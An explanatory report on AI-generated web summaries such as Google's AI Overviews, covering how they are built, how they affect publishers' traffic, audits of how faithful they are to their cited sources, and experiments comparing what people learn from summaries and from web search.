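# AI Summaries of the Web: What They Do to Readers and to the Sources They Draw On

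## What is an AI summary of the web, and what does it replace?

An AI summary of the web is an answer written from several web pages by a language model, a program trained to produce text. The reader sees it above the links to those pages, or instead of them. For some searches, Google shows a summary called an AI Overview on its ordinary results page. Google's AI Mode and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT give similar answers in conversation. For most of the web's history, search engines ranked pages and left people to open them.

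People often treat two worries about this change as one. The first is that readers may end up less informed, and less able to judge a source, than if they had opened the pages. The second is about publishers, meaning anyone who runs a website with original content, from a newspaper to Wikipedia or a hobbyist. Many depend on visits, and if summaries reduce those visits, publishers have less reason to write and later summaries may have less to draw on.

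### From a question to an answer

Take a parent who asks Google whether she should call a doctor because her child has bumped his head.

Google first decides whether to show a summary for a search. According to its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, overviews help people get the gist of a complicated question quickly and are meant for searches where they add something to the ordinary results. Google also withholds them on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but it does not publish the criteria, so outsiders have to infer them from which searches produce overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did this with 55,393 searches in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Overviews appeared for 84.3% of searches that began with "how", 47.9% of those that began with "who" and only 3.4% of two-word searches. The rate also varied by topic. It was 7.5% for politics and 26.6%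 for health, even though health is about as sensitive a subject.

The parent's search is a long question about health, so she will almost certainly get an overview. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. Half were longer than 30 words, and overviews appeared for 96.4% of the full set.

Next the system collects pages. In the general method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Google adds a step called query fan-out, which Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, has explained in comments reported by Search Engine Journal. The system breaks a complex query into several smaller ones, runs them in parallel and merges the results. For the parent's question about the bumped head, one smaller query might cover the signs of concussion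 in children and another might cover when to go to an emergency department.

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) points out that the pages come from the same index as the ordinary results, but they need not come from the top of the list. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same search. In the health audit, overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results. Fan-out probably explains part of this gap, since a page that ranks poorly for the question as typed can rank well for a sub-query.

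A version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes the answer. Answers in the health audit averaged 283 words. Each is a new text that combines material from several pages and has no named author. Google argues that a model fabricates less when it bases its answer on retrieved pages than when relying only on its training, though auditors still find statements that none of the cited pages supports.

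The system also attaches citations, links that should let the reader trace a claim back to a page. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight per overview, ranging from one to 32. Agnoli and colleagues found no sources in 327 of 3,481 overviews, and such overviews were more common for questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

Finally, Google places the overview above the ranked links, sometimes below a paid advertisement, and hides the end of a long overview behind a "Show more" button. This pushes down the links that used to come first. Our parent reads an answer first and has to scroll to see which hospitals or health services have written about the same topic.

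### How it differs from the older results page

The older search results page gave each link a title and a snippet, a line or two that the search engine copied from the linked page. Google later began showing one such extract in a box at the top. Each extract quotes a single page and appears beside a link to it, but the text often cuts off before the explanation is complete.

Snippets seem to have brought publishers more visitors than they took away. Liu mentions a 2019 experiment at Google in which a display much like a listing without its snippet cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. Research on news aggregators, which show headlines and extracts from many papers, mostly points the same way. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reviews studies which found that Spanish publishers lost visits when Google News became unavailable in Spain,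 but it warns against applying this result to AI Overviews. An aggregator mainly sends people to other sites, whereas an overview can satisfy them without a further visit. An overview also makes some of the choices that a list of links left to the user. Google decided which pages to list and the user decided which of them to believe, but in an overview the sources have already been chosen and weighed.

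AI Mode replaces the usual list of results with an answer the user can reply to. It began as an experiment for paying subscribers in March 2025, opened to all users in the United States that May, and reached more than 40 additional countries in October 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). In May 2026 Google's Robby Stein announced that users could go straight from an overview to follow-up questions in AI Mode (gihyo.jp, 2026), and by July Pichai was describing overviews and AI Mode as one search experience (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026).

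Chatbots differ from both because people choose to use them. An overview appears unrequested on a page people were already using, and Xu and colleagues suspect that many readers do not realise a machine wrote it. A chatbot can also answer from its training alone, without retrieving any pages to summarise or cite. This still seems to be the usual case. According to figures from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, reported by Drecksler (2026), only 6.8% of ChatGPT queries on American desktop computers produced a cited answer by May 2026, even after citations had risen more than fivefold over the year. Evidence about chatbots in general therefore may not apply to AI Overviews.

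### How many people see AI summaries, and how often

Google made AI Overviews part of ordinary search in the United States in May 2024. They had reached more than 100 countries by early 2025, when Google began introducing them in the European Union. In May 2026, *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over one billion for AI Mode. Google's separate chatbot app, Gemini, reached one billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These are Google's own counts, and a "user" of AI Overviews is presumably anyone whose search brought one up.

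It is harder to say how often Google shows an AI overview, because published estimates range from about one search in seven to nearly all searches. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a browser extension to record the searches of about a thousand American volunteers and saw overviews on roughly 42% of them. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found overviews on 18% of real users' searches in March 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Similarweb and Semrush, which sell search data to marketers, gave figures of 43% and 48% in mid-2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

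| Who counted | Which searches | When | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Fortune | Searches by real users | March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Searches by US volunteers on desktop computers | January–February 2026 | about 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries phrased as questions | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
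| Similarweb, in Search Engine Roundtable | The firm's own search data | mid-2026 | 43% |
| Semrush, in Search Engine Roundtable | The firm's own search data | mid-2026 | 48% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | September 2026 | 96.4% |

Growth explains part of the spread, as Similarweb's figure rose from 15% to 43% in a year. But Xu and colleagues found 13.7% a few weeks after Agarwal and Sen had found 42%, because the two teams were counting different things.

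Xu and colleagues took their searches from Google's public list of trending queries, which reflects whatever is in the news. Just over half were about sport, where people tend to type two team names to find a score, and overviews appeared for 9.8% of these searches. Only about 8% of all the searches were phrased as questions. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the questions and 9.5% of the other searches, or 13.7% overall. If half the searches had been questions, the same two rates would have given an overall share of 37%. The share also varied with each day's mix of searches, rising to 32.1% on April 2, 2026, when the Artemis II mission launched.

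Agarwal and Sen counted the searches their volunteers typed over two ordinary weeks, including personal ones. Their figure is probably the closest of these to what people see in daily use, though the volunteers came from a site for paid survey-takers and used Chrome on a desktop computer. The marketing firms' shares depend on which searches they track. A keyword list with many informational phrases will show more overviews than one full of brand names, and the firms' clients have little interest in phrases that bring no business. No single percentage fits every searcher, because overviews appear most of the time when people type whole questions but seldom when they type names. Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may be more exposed for this reason.

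### The exchange of content for visitors

The open web has run on an informal exchange between search engines and websites. Search engines use crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, to build an index of copied pages, and in return they send visitors to those pages. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) calls this a "crawl-for-traffic social contract" and cites data from the network company Cloudflare showing that in mid-2025 Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent. Agarwal and Sen call the relationship symbiotic. Search engines need a steady supply of good pages to show, and websites need search engines to help people find them.

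Publishers benefit from visitors in different ways. A newspaper shows them advertisements and hopes that some will subscribe. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages Google's overviews cite carry display advertising, so a lost visit often means a lost ad view. Wikipedia has no advertisements, but it asks its readers for donations and draws its volunteer editors from among them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite industry estimates that 70 to 80% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from search. A hobbyist may gain only a correction from a stranger or a new forum member.

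A site that disliked the bargain could always leave it by blocking the crawler, but it would then disappear from the search results. AI Overviews drew on the same index as the links, and until 2026, as Liu explains, a site could keep its text out of the overviews only by giving up search traffic as well. Google opened a separate opt-out to all websites on August 31, 2026. It still copies the pages of sites that stay in, as it did before AI Overviews, but it may now use a page to answer a question without sending the page a reader.

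Google denies that publishers are worse off. In July 2026, Pichai said that its AI features were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. That total doesn't show whether publishers gain or lose, because it isn't compared with the clicks that the same searches would have produced without the features.

### Two meanings of "substitute"

People on both sides of this dispute ask whether AI summaries are a substitute for their sources, but the word has two meanings. A summary can be a substitute because it serves the reader as well as the source would have, teaching her as much and as reliably. It can also be a substitute because it draws away people who would have visited the source. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use the word in this second, commercial sense, and call a summary a "complement" if it sends a publisher more readers than it takes away.

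An AI summary can replace a visit to a page without giving the reader what the page would have given, as the example of the parent asking about a bumped head shows. When Agnoli and colleagues put her question to Google, the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the pages it cited. Most parents would find the answer clear and close the browser. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people click a cited source in only about 1% of visits to an overview. If the parent would otherwise have opened one of those pages, its publisher has lost a visitor. She may also sit up half the night with a tired child because of advice that the cited pages don't contain. The advice could still be sound, but she has no way to tell.

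This can happen because a reader decides whether to open a page before she has seen it, and she can go only by whether the answer in front of her looks complete. An answer can look complete even if it omits a warning in the page's second paragraph. By contrast, someone who wants the date of a match may get it correctly from an overview, and no publisher loses anything, because he would otherwise have read it in the snippet under the first link.

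User satisfaction doesn't show that a summary replaces a page in both senses. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, an extension hid overviews from some of the volunteers. Those who still had them clicked through to roughly 40% fewer websites on the affected searches, and the two groups rated their searches about equally well. This is good evidence of substitution in the commercial sense but weak evidence about what people learned, since a reader who never opened the page can't compare the summary with it.

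## How faithful are the summaries to their sources?

In 2025 and 2026, several teams checked AI answers against their sources. The failure rates they reported range from about one in nine claims to nearly half of all answers, largely because the teams counted different things.

### Four ways to go wrong

A summary can contradict a page it cites. In spring 2026 an AI Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) mentions a more harmful case, in which Google's AI answer linked abortion to higher risks of infection and haemorrhage, although the study behind the claim had found those risks in women who decided against an abortion.

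A summary can also add something that appears in none of the pages it cites. Xu and colleagues found an overview that listed AXS as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella festival, though no cited page mentioned AXS. The advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head was another such addition.

Summaries sometimes keep a fact but drop its qualification. One overview presented a guess as a schedule when it gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. One cited page had given that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another had mentioned only that the show usually lasts three and a half hours. In science and medicine, dropping a qualification can turn a finding about one group of patients into advice for everyone.

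Finally, a summary can be faithful to its source and still be false, because the source is bad. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked Meta's chatbot whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Only in its sixth paragraph did the chatbot say that it could find no official confirmation.

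### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues ran their 55,393 trending searches over 40 days, from March 13 to April 21, 2026, and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split each overview into single factual claims, about 13 on average, so a sentence giving a date and a place became two claims. The model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited and assigned it one of five verdicts.

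| Verdict | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Statements that conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The bottom three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. For 4.1% of all claims, at least one cited page conflicted with the claim, and for 7.0% the researchers found nothing about it in the text they could retrieve. About 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, but fewer than 3% had more unsupported claims than supported ones. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

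The 7.0% probably overstates the problem. The researchers did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, which received 14.2% of the citations, so a claim that came from a video would look made up. About 60% of the "incorrect" and "omitted" claims were in overviews that cited at least one of these unread pages. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That figure is too low, because it counts claims that a readable page contradicted as supported. Counting only the "omitted" claims among them as supported would leave about 6.7%.

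Live information also caused some correct claims to be marked as unsupported. An overview might give the correct temperature, but the weather page would show a different one by the time the researchers' crawler retrieved it. This was the main reason that only 48% of claims in the climate category were marked as supported.

Google replied, according to NPR, that overviews sometimes draw on several pages. This might explain a claim that the model inferred from two pages together, but a reader who followed the links would still not find the claim stated on either page.

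The method also misses some failures. It checks only what an overview contains, so it can't detect a warning that the overview left out. It classified the end time of the Oscars as "vague", and therefore as supported. A claim copied accurately from a propaganda site would count as "clear".

### What doctors found missing

Agnoli and colleagues came closer to measuring omissions. They took 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set of test conversations published by OpenAI. For each question, physicians had listed what a good answer should include and avoid. The researchers used these lists to grade the overviews, and separately compared the overviews' statements with the cited pages.

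A classifier trained to judge whether a document supports a statement found support in the cited pages for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than human checkers, so the researchers corrected for this and estimated that 56.7% had support, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. Of all the statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

That leaves about 43% of cited statements unsupported, roughly four times the rate in the larger audit. The subject alone can't explain the gap, because health was the most faithful category in the audit by Xu and colleagues, with support for 94.8% of claims. But their health sample was just 74 overviews, all for trending searches, whereas many of the HealthBench questions describe one patient's situation at length. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview,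 while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at pages attached to the statement itself. The choice of tool mattered too. Oumi, which developed the classifier, had earlier used it to test overviews and found support for 67% of statements, well below the 89% in the larger audit. Long medical questions are a harder case, and the true rate of unsupported statements for everyday searches is probably much nearer to 11% than to 43%.

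The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness when measured against the physicians' lists. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had listed at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made such a claim. Some of the errors were dangerous, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews did much better in emergencies, recommending care with suitable urgency 94.9% of the time.

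A language model, GPT-4.1, did this grading, though in a separate check it agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with one another. The completeness score is low partly because HealthBench designed its lists for longer chatbot answers. The score is also only indirect evidence of dropped qualifications, because it doesn't show whether a warning missing from an overview appeared on the cited page.

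Accurate overviews were no more faithful to their sources than inaccurate ones. The correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.01, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write largely from what it learned in training, or may produce an answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, but they could not test either idea. If either is right, a citation lets the reader check a claim but may not show where the claim came from.

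### Are the cited pages any good?

Studies of source quality appear to conflict. Aral and colleagues ran identical searches in 2024 and 2025 and looked up the sites that appeared in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that rates the reliability of news sources. Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than the ordinary results did. But the database covered only about a fifth of the sites. The researchers also merged its medium and low ratings into a single "low" group, so a site with an uneven record counted the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories.

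Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a finer measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Pages cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for links on the first page of results. This measure also had gaps, covering 60.4% of the overviews' citations and 48.6% of the first-page links.

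The different result more likely comes from the choice of searches than from the finer measure. When Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the overviews still scored higher, though a third measure, based on how news sites link to one another, showed no significant difference. Aral and colleagues drew most of their searches from older research collections of questions, while Xu and colleagues used whatever was trending in 2026. Half of the first-page links in the later study led to social media, forums or video platforms, compared with 14.2% of the overviews' citations, and these links pull down the first page's average.

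AI overviews appear to cite better pages than the first page of search results taken as a whole, but their sources are about as good as, or slightly worse than, the links near the top, where people do most of their reading. When Xu and colleagues compared sources search by search, the first link scored 0.777 and the overview's citations 0.740. With the first five links, the scores were almost level, at 0.740 and 0.734, and the overviews scored higher only when the comparison included ten links or more. In the health audit, the top five ordinary results did slightly better than the overviews' sources on four of six criteria, such as disclosing who pays for a page. Overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, while ordinary results included more government and academic sites.

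Of the domains cited in the overviews, 29.8% were missing from the first page of results. Their pages had an average quality score of 0.757, compared with 0.724 for cited pages whose sites did appear there. Looking beyond the first page therefore doesn't seem to lower the quality of an overview's sources.

However, better pages might not produce more faithful summaries. Xu and colleagues state that source quality and fidelity are "largely independent", which would mean that Google can't fix unsupported claims just by choosing more reputable sites. They report no direct test of this, and their category averages suggest some connection. In the five most faithful categories, which include health and science, the cited sources had average quality scores of about 0.74 or higher. In shopping, technology, and jobs and education, all near the bottom for fidelity, the averages were below 0.69. The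 claim may still hold for individual overviews, but it needs testing.

### Questions about the news

Chatbots can be very accurate about the day's news when the question is well formed. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou describe asking six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each question was about a detail from a story that one of six BBC services had published that day. Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services, but only 79.3% for the Hindi service.

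The chatbots could read Hindi well enough, but they often failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English page on the same broad subject. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. Across all six services, failed searches and substituted pages caused over 70% of the 1,497 wrong answers. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer.

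So the test measured how well chatbots found the right page more than how faithfully they summarized it. The answer about the sailors differed from the BBC's figure but matched the page the chatbot had found. The BBC also tries to stop AI companies from copying its pages, which puts chatbots that comply at a disadvantage in the test.

For four days, Suzgun and Zou also planted a small false detail in each question about American and Canadian news, such as a statement credited to the wrong person. Four leading chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. People often misremember names and events, so the scores above 90% reflect favourable conditions. Accuracy also dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots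 answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

Journalists have judged AI news answers more harshly. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Reviewers found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a sourcing problem in 31%. The EBU was still using these figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

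The EBU (2025) reported major accuracy problems in 20% of answers and some improvement since an earlier BBC test. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Four months later, a version of Gemini came top in the Stanford test. The models had changed by then, but the tests also measured different things. The Stanford test used multiple-choice questions with one right option, while the journalists in the EBU test could fail an answer with every fact correct if it didn't make clear where the facts came from. Public broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they want AI companies to credit their work, but readers who want to check an answer also need clear sourcing.

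### The right standard

Most of these audits hold summaries to a demanding standard, such as full support from the cited pages, or agreement with a physician's list or with the exact details of a BBC report. That is reasonable for judging citations, because a link implies that the page behind it supports the claim. It is less useful for deciding whether people were better off with the old results page, where they would have read a snippet or opened one or two of the first links. Those pages also have errors and omissions.

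In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against the physicians' lists but did not grade the ordinary results the same way. An ordinary health page is written for everyone with a condition, so it might well earn fewer points than an overview written to answer one patient's question. The overviews' low scores are good evidence that they fall short of a careful doctor, but the scores can't show that patients learned more from the pages they used to open.

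NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, made the missing comparison on a small scale. In July 2026 they tested six chatbots and four search engines on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. For each story, they asked a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. NPR then counted outright failures, which were AI answers that did nothing to challenge the story and first pages of search results where every relevant link repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries on search pages failed more often. Google's summaries corrected most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to correct most of those they addressed.

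This way of counting is lenient towards ordinary search, because a single sound link at the bottom of the page was enough to avoid a failure, whether or not anyone would have clicked on it. The chatbots' advantage over ordinary search is therefore probably larger than the test suggests, and the summaries may compare less badly with the links people actually open. Google objected that such questions are rare. Thirty questions about state propaganda are indeed a poor guide to how overviews compare with ordinary results on a search about a child's bumped head.

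## Do people learn less from a summary than from the sources?

Readers may learn less from a summary, even a faithful one, than from its sources. To test this, researchers give some people an AI answer and others a search engine or a human-written text, and compare what the groups know. One team found that people learned less deeply from AI, two found little difference, and another found that people remembered more from AI-written text. The teams tested different kinds of knowledge, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

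### Recall, belief and depth

Suppose the parent whose child bumped his head has now read about concussion. She has recall if she can list the warning signs when asked. Her beliefs have improved if she is more likely than before to accept true claims about concussion and reject false ones. She has roughly what researchers mean by depth if she can tell a babysitter what to watch for overnight, explain why it matters and adjust the advice for a child who already has a fever. Depth is the hardest of the three to score.

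Someone can do well on one of these and badly on another. The parent could remember that an overview told her to keep the child awake but doubt the advice. She could also believe only true things about concussion but have little to tell the babysitter.

### Advice written from links and from summaries

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, make the main case that people learn less from summaries. They ran seven experiments, online and in the laboratory, with 10,462 participants in all. In the basic task, participants looked up a practical subject and then wrote advice about it for someone else.

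*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants, imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. One group read about gardening through Google and the other through ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote the friend advice. This resembles ordinary use, but it leaves open whether ChatGPT simply gave people different or fewer facts than the websites did.

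The second experiment dealt with that problem. Its 1,979 participants could each type only one query, and instead of real search results they all received results the researchers had prepared, either as a list of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Both versions contained the same core facts, so any difference between the groups had to come mainly from how the facts were presented.

The third experiment is the closest to everyday searching. Participants looked for advice on a healthier lifestyle, using either Google's ordinary links or its AI Overview. Because both groups used Google, their opinions of ChatGPT could not explain the result.

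Across these experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought and time into the advice they wrote and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was also shorter, less original, and more similar from person to person.

Melumad and Yun also tested an AI summary accompanied by live web links. Participants who used it still reported shallower knowledge than people who learned from web links alone. The same pattern held across all the experiments, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

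These results might reflect only how the writers felt about their work, so the researchers also showed the advice to 1,501 other people who did not know how the writers had looked up the subject. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that these readers found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. This is the best evidence that the difference was not just in how the writers felt, since the readers had no stake in either method.

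The abstract and Hedrih's account give the direction of the difference but not its size, so it is harder to tell how much it matters. With samples this large, even a very small gap can be statistically significant. If the first experiment had two equal groups, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation (a common measure of how widely scores spread) would have been enough, though few people would notice a gap that small in a friend's gardening advice.

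The measures of depth have limits too. Melumad and Yun combined participants' own reports with human judges' opinions and the output of text-analysis software. None of these directly measures whether the advice was correct, and long, original advice can still be wrong. In the second experiment, everyone in the summary group read the same text, while people in the other group could open different links. This complicates the originality measure, because some of the variety in the second group's advice may come from differences in what they read.

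The second experiment also removed the differences in content that exist between real summaries and web pages. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots exposed people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search did. If a real summary omits information from the pages, its readers have less to learn from as well as less work to do. However, a searcher may open two poor pages and miss information that a good summary would have included.

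### Does the work of searching build the knowledge?

Melumad and Yun attribute their results to the work that a summary saves the reader. Someone who searches the web for gardening advice has to guess which links are worth opening. She then reads pages that overlap and sometimes disagree, for example about when to plant tomatoes, decides which advice fits her garden, and organizes the material herself. Someone who reads a summary gets the material already selected and organized. On this theory, she may take in the same facts but form fewer connections between them, so she has less to draw on when a friend asks for help.

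*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, an eye-tracking study of students, similarly argues that ordinary searching takes more time and effort, because people must choose keywords, inspect results and compare pages, but also gives them chances to meet varied information and tell good sources from bad ones. The study suggests that students use AI to clarify a problem or find keywords, then confirm the facts with a search engine. Putting links beside a summary may not be enough to get students to do this, since participants in Melumad and Yun's version with links still reported shallower knowledge.

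An earlier experiment had similar results. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) compared students who used a language model to investigate a scientific question with students who used a search engine. Those who used a language model found the task less mentally demanding, but they investigated the question less deeply.

At least two other things could explain the results: time and motivation. People who used summaries spent fewer minutes on the subject, and a person who reads about gardening for longer will usually have more to write about it, whether or not she combined the pages herself. People who feel that a machine did the work may also know just as much but not bother to write it all down. The blind readers could not tell these cases apart, because they saw only the finished advice.

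If people learn less from summaries because they spend less time studying, they can make up the loss by asking a chatbot more questions. If they learn less because they don't find and combine sources themselves, more summaries will help less, however accurate they are. An experiment could separate these explanations by having both groups study for the same number of minutes, and could address motivation by paying participants for good answers on a test of understanding.

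One small experiment suggests that less effort does not always mean weaker memory. Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and engaging with AI*, asked 60 people to answer essay questions using either a chatbot or ordinary web search, then gave them a surprise memory test. The two groups reported different workloads but remembered similar amounts. Sixty people are too few to rule out a moderate difference in memory. Still, the result fits the idea that summaries, if they harm learning at all, reduce its depth more than they reduce recall.

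### Political facts

The best-known evidence that people learn equally well from AI comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Its researchers surveyed British adults after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice. They then ran randomised trials to test whether such use was likely to misinform voters.

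*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 participants. Only the first trial, with 1,147 people, compared AI with search. The other 1,711 people all used AI, and the researchers varied the AI's instructions.

In the first trial, participants read 16 statements, eight true and eight false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They rated their agreement with each on a seven-point scale, researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and then rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings changed without research. For the research, 584 people used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and 563 used a search engine.

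Both groups ended up better informed. In the AI group, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. In the search group, agreement with true statements rose by 0.08 and agreement with false ones fell by 0.10. These changes are small on a seven-point scale. After allowing for the topics people did not research, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and search.

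This does not show that the two were equal. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction, on the scale of their statistical model, as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02 in favour of AI, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. To establish equality, that whole range would have to fit inside the negligible zone, but it is more than twice as wide. The researchers instead took the range enclosing the zone as support for equality, which reverses the usual test. Doing research at all had an effect of 0.26 on the same scale, so the data are compatible with a loss from using AI as large as a third of that effect, or a gain as large as half of it.

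The trial does provide good evidence against the fear that people who ask chatbots about politics come away believing more falsehoods than before. On average, beliefs moved towards the truth with all three families of models. In the second trial, the researchers found no sign that people's beliefs changed differently when GPT-4o was told to be persuasive or to agree with the user's existing views. In its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the AI Security Institute concludes that worries about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated.

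The trial is less informative about AI summaries of the web because its chatbots could not search. They answered from what they had learned in training, so no one in the AI group read a summary of current pages. To make the same comparison today, researchers would have to prevent the search group from seeing AI summaries.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found a similar result in the United States. They ran two nationally representative survey experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, and registered their six hypotheses in advance. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google search or no outside help. The ChatGPT users learned more than people who had no help and felt confident about what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from the Google users on either measure.

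On one measure, people who used ChatGPT directly did better than people who used Google. They understood the material they had researched better. This doesn't necessarily contradict Melumad and Yun, because understanding a text is different from using it to produce something of your own. A chatbot's answer is short and addresses the question, so it is probably easier to follow than several web pages written for other purposes. A reader could understand every sentence and still have little to add when a friend asks for advice.

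### Reading about history without searching

The results most favourable to AI come from experiments in which nobody searched. *Generating the Past* (*Social Science Computer Review*, 2025) reports two experiments from spring 2024. Participants read a short text about a historical event, written either by people or by GPT-4o, and then answered factual questions about it.

In the first experiment, 193 participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Some read text from a blog post by experts at the University of Washington, and others read text by ChatGPT. The researchers had given ChatGPT five questions with their answers and asked for a 500-word overview that would let a reader answer them. Readers of the AI text scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the AI text did better than about 68% of those who read the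 human text.

This comparison favoured ChatGPT, which was given the test questions before it wrote its text. The experts' post also contained all the answers, but its writers had no reason to emphasise them. The second experiment largely removed this advantage. The researchers lightly edited Wikipedia articles on the Seattle strike and on the Third World Liberation Front, a student protest movement of 1968, to match the length of the AI texts. They wrote the questions only after all the texts were ready, choosing facts that every version contained. There were about 1,900 participants, who resembled the American population on several measures. Those who read the standard AI summaries again scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than those who read the Wikipedia articles.

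Knowing that a machine had written the text made no significant difference. Readers of deliberately conservative or liberal AI summaries also outscored readers of Wikipedia. The researchers found gains across levels of income, education and digital literacy.

The likely reason is plain writing. The AI texts tended to have shorter sentences and scored as easier to read on two standard formulas, although there were too few texts to test this properly. If plain writing is the reason, a good human editor could achieve much the same effect. Cutting the Wikipedia articles to length may also have made them harder to learn from, because cuts can remove the links between an article's points.

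The experiments provide little evidence about how summaries compare with searching. Each participant received one text, and the researchers made sure it contained the facts they would ask about. Participants did not have to choose a page, and the AI had little chance to leave out an answer or get it wrong. In audits of real overviews, missing and wrong answers were both common for some kinds of question. It is fair to conclude that a clear, accurate summary helps people remember facts better than a less readable text of the same length.

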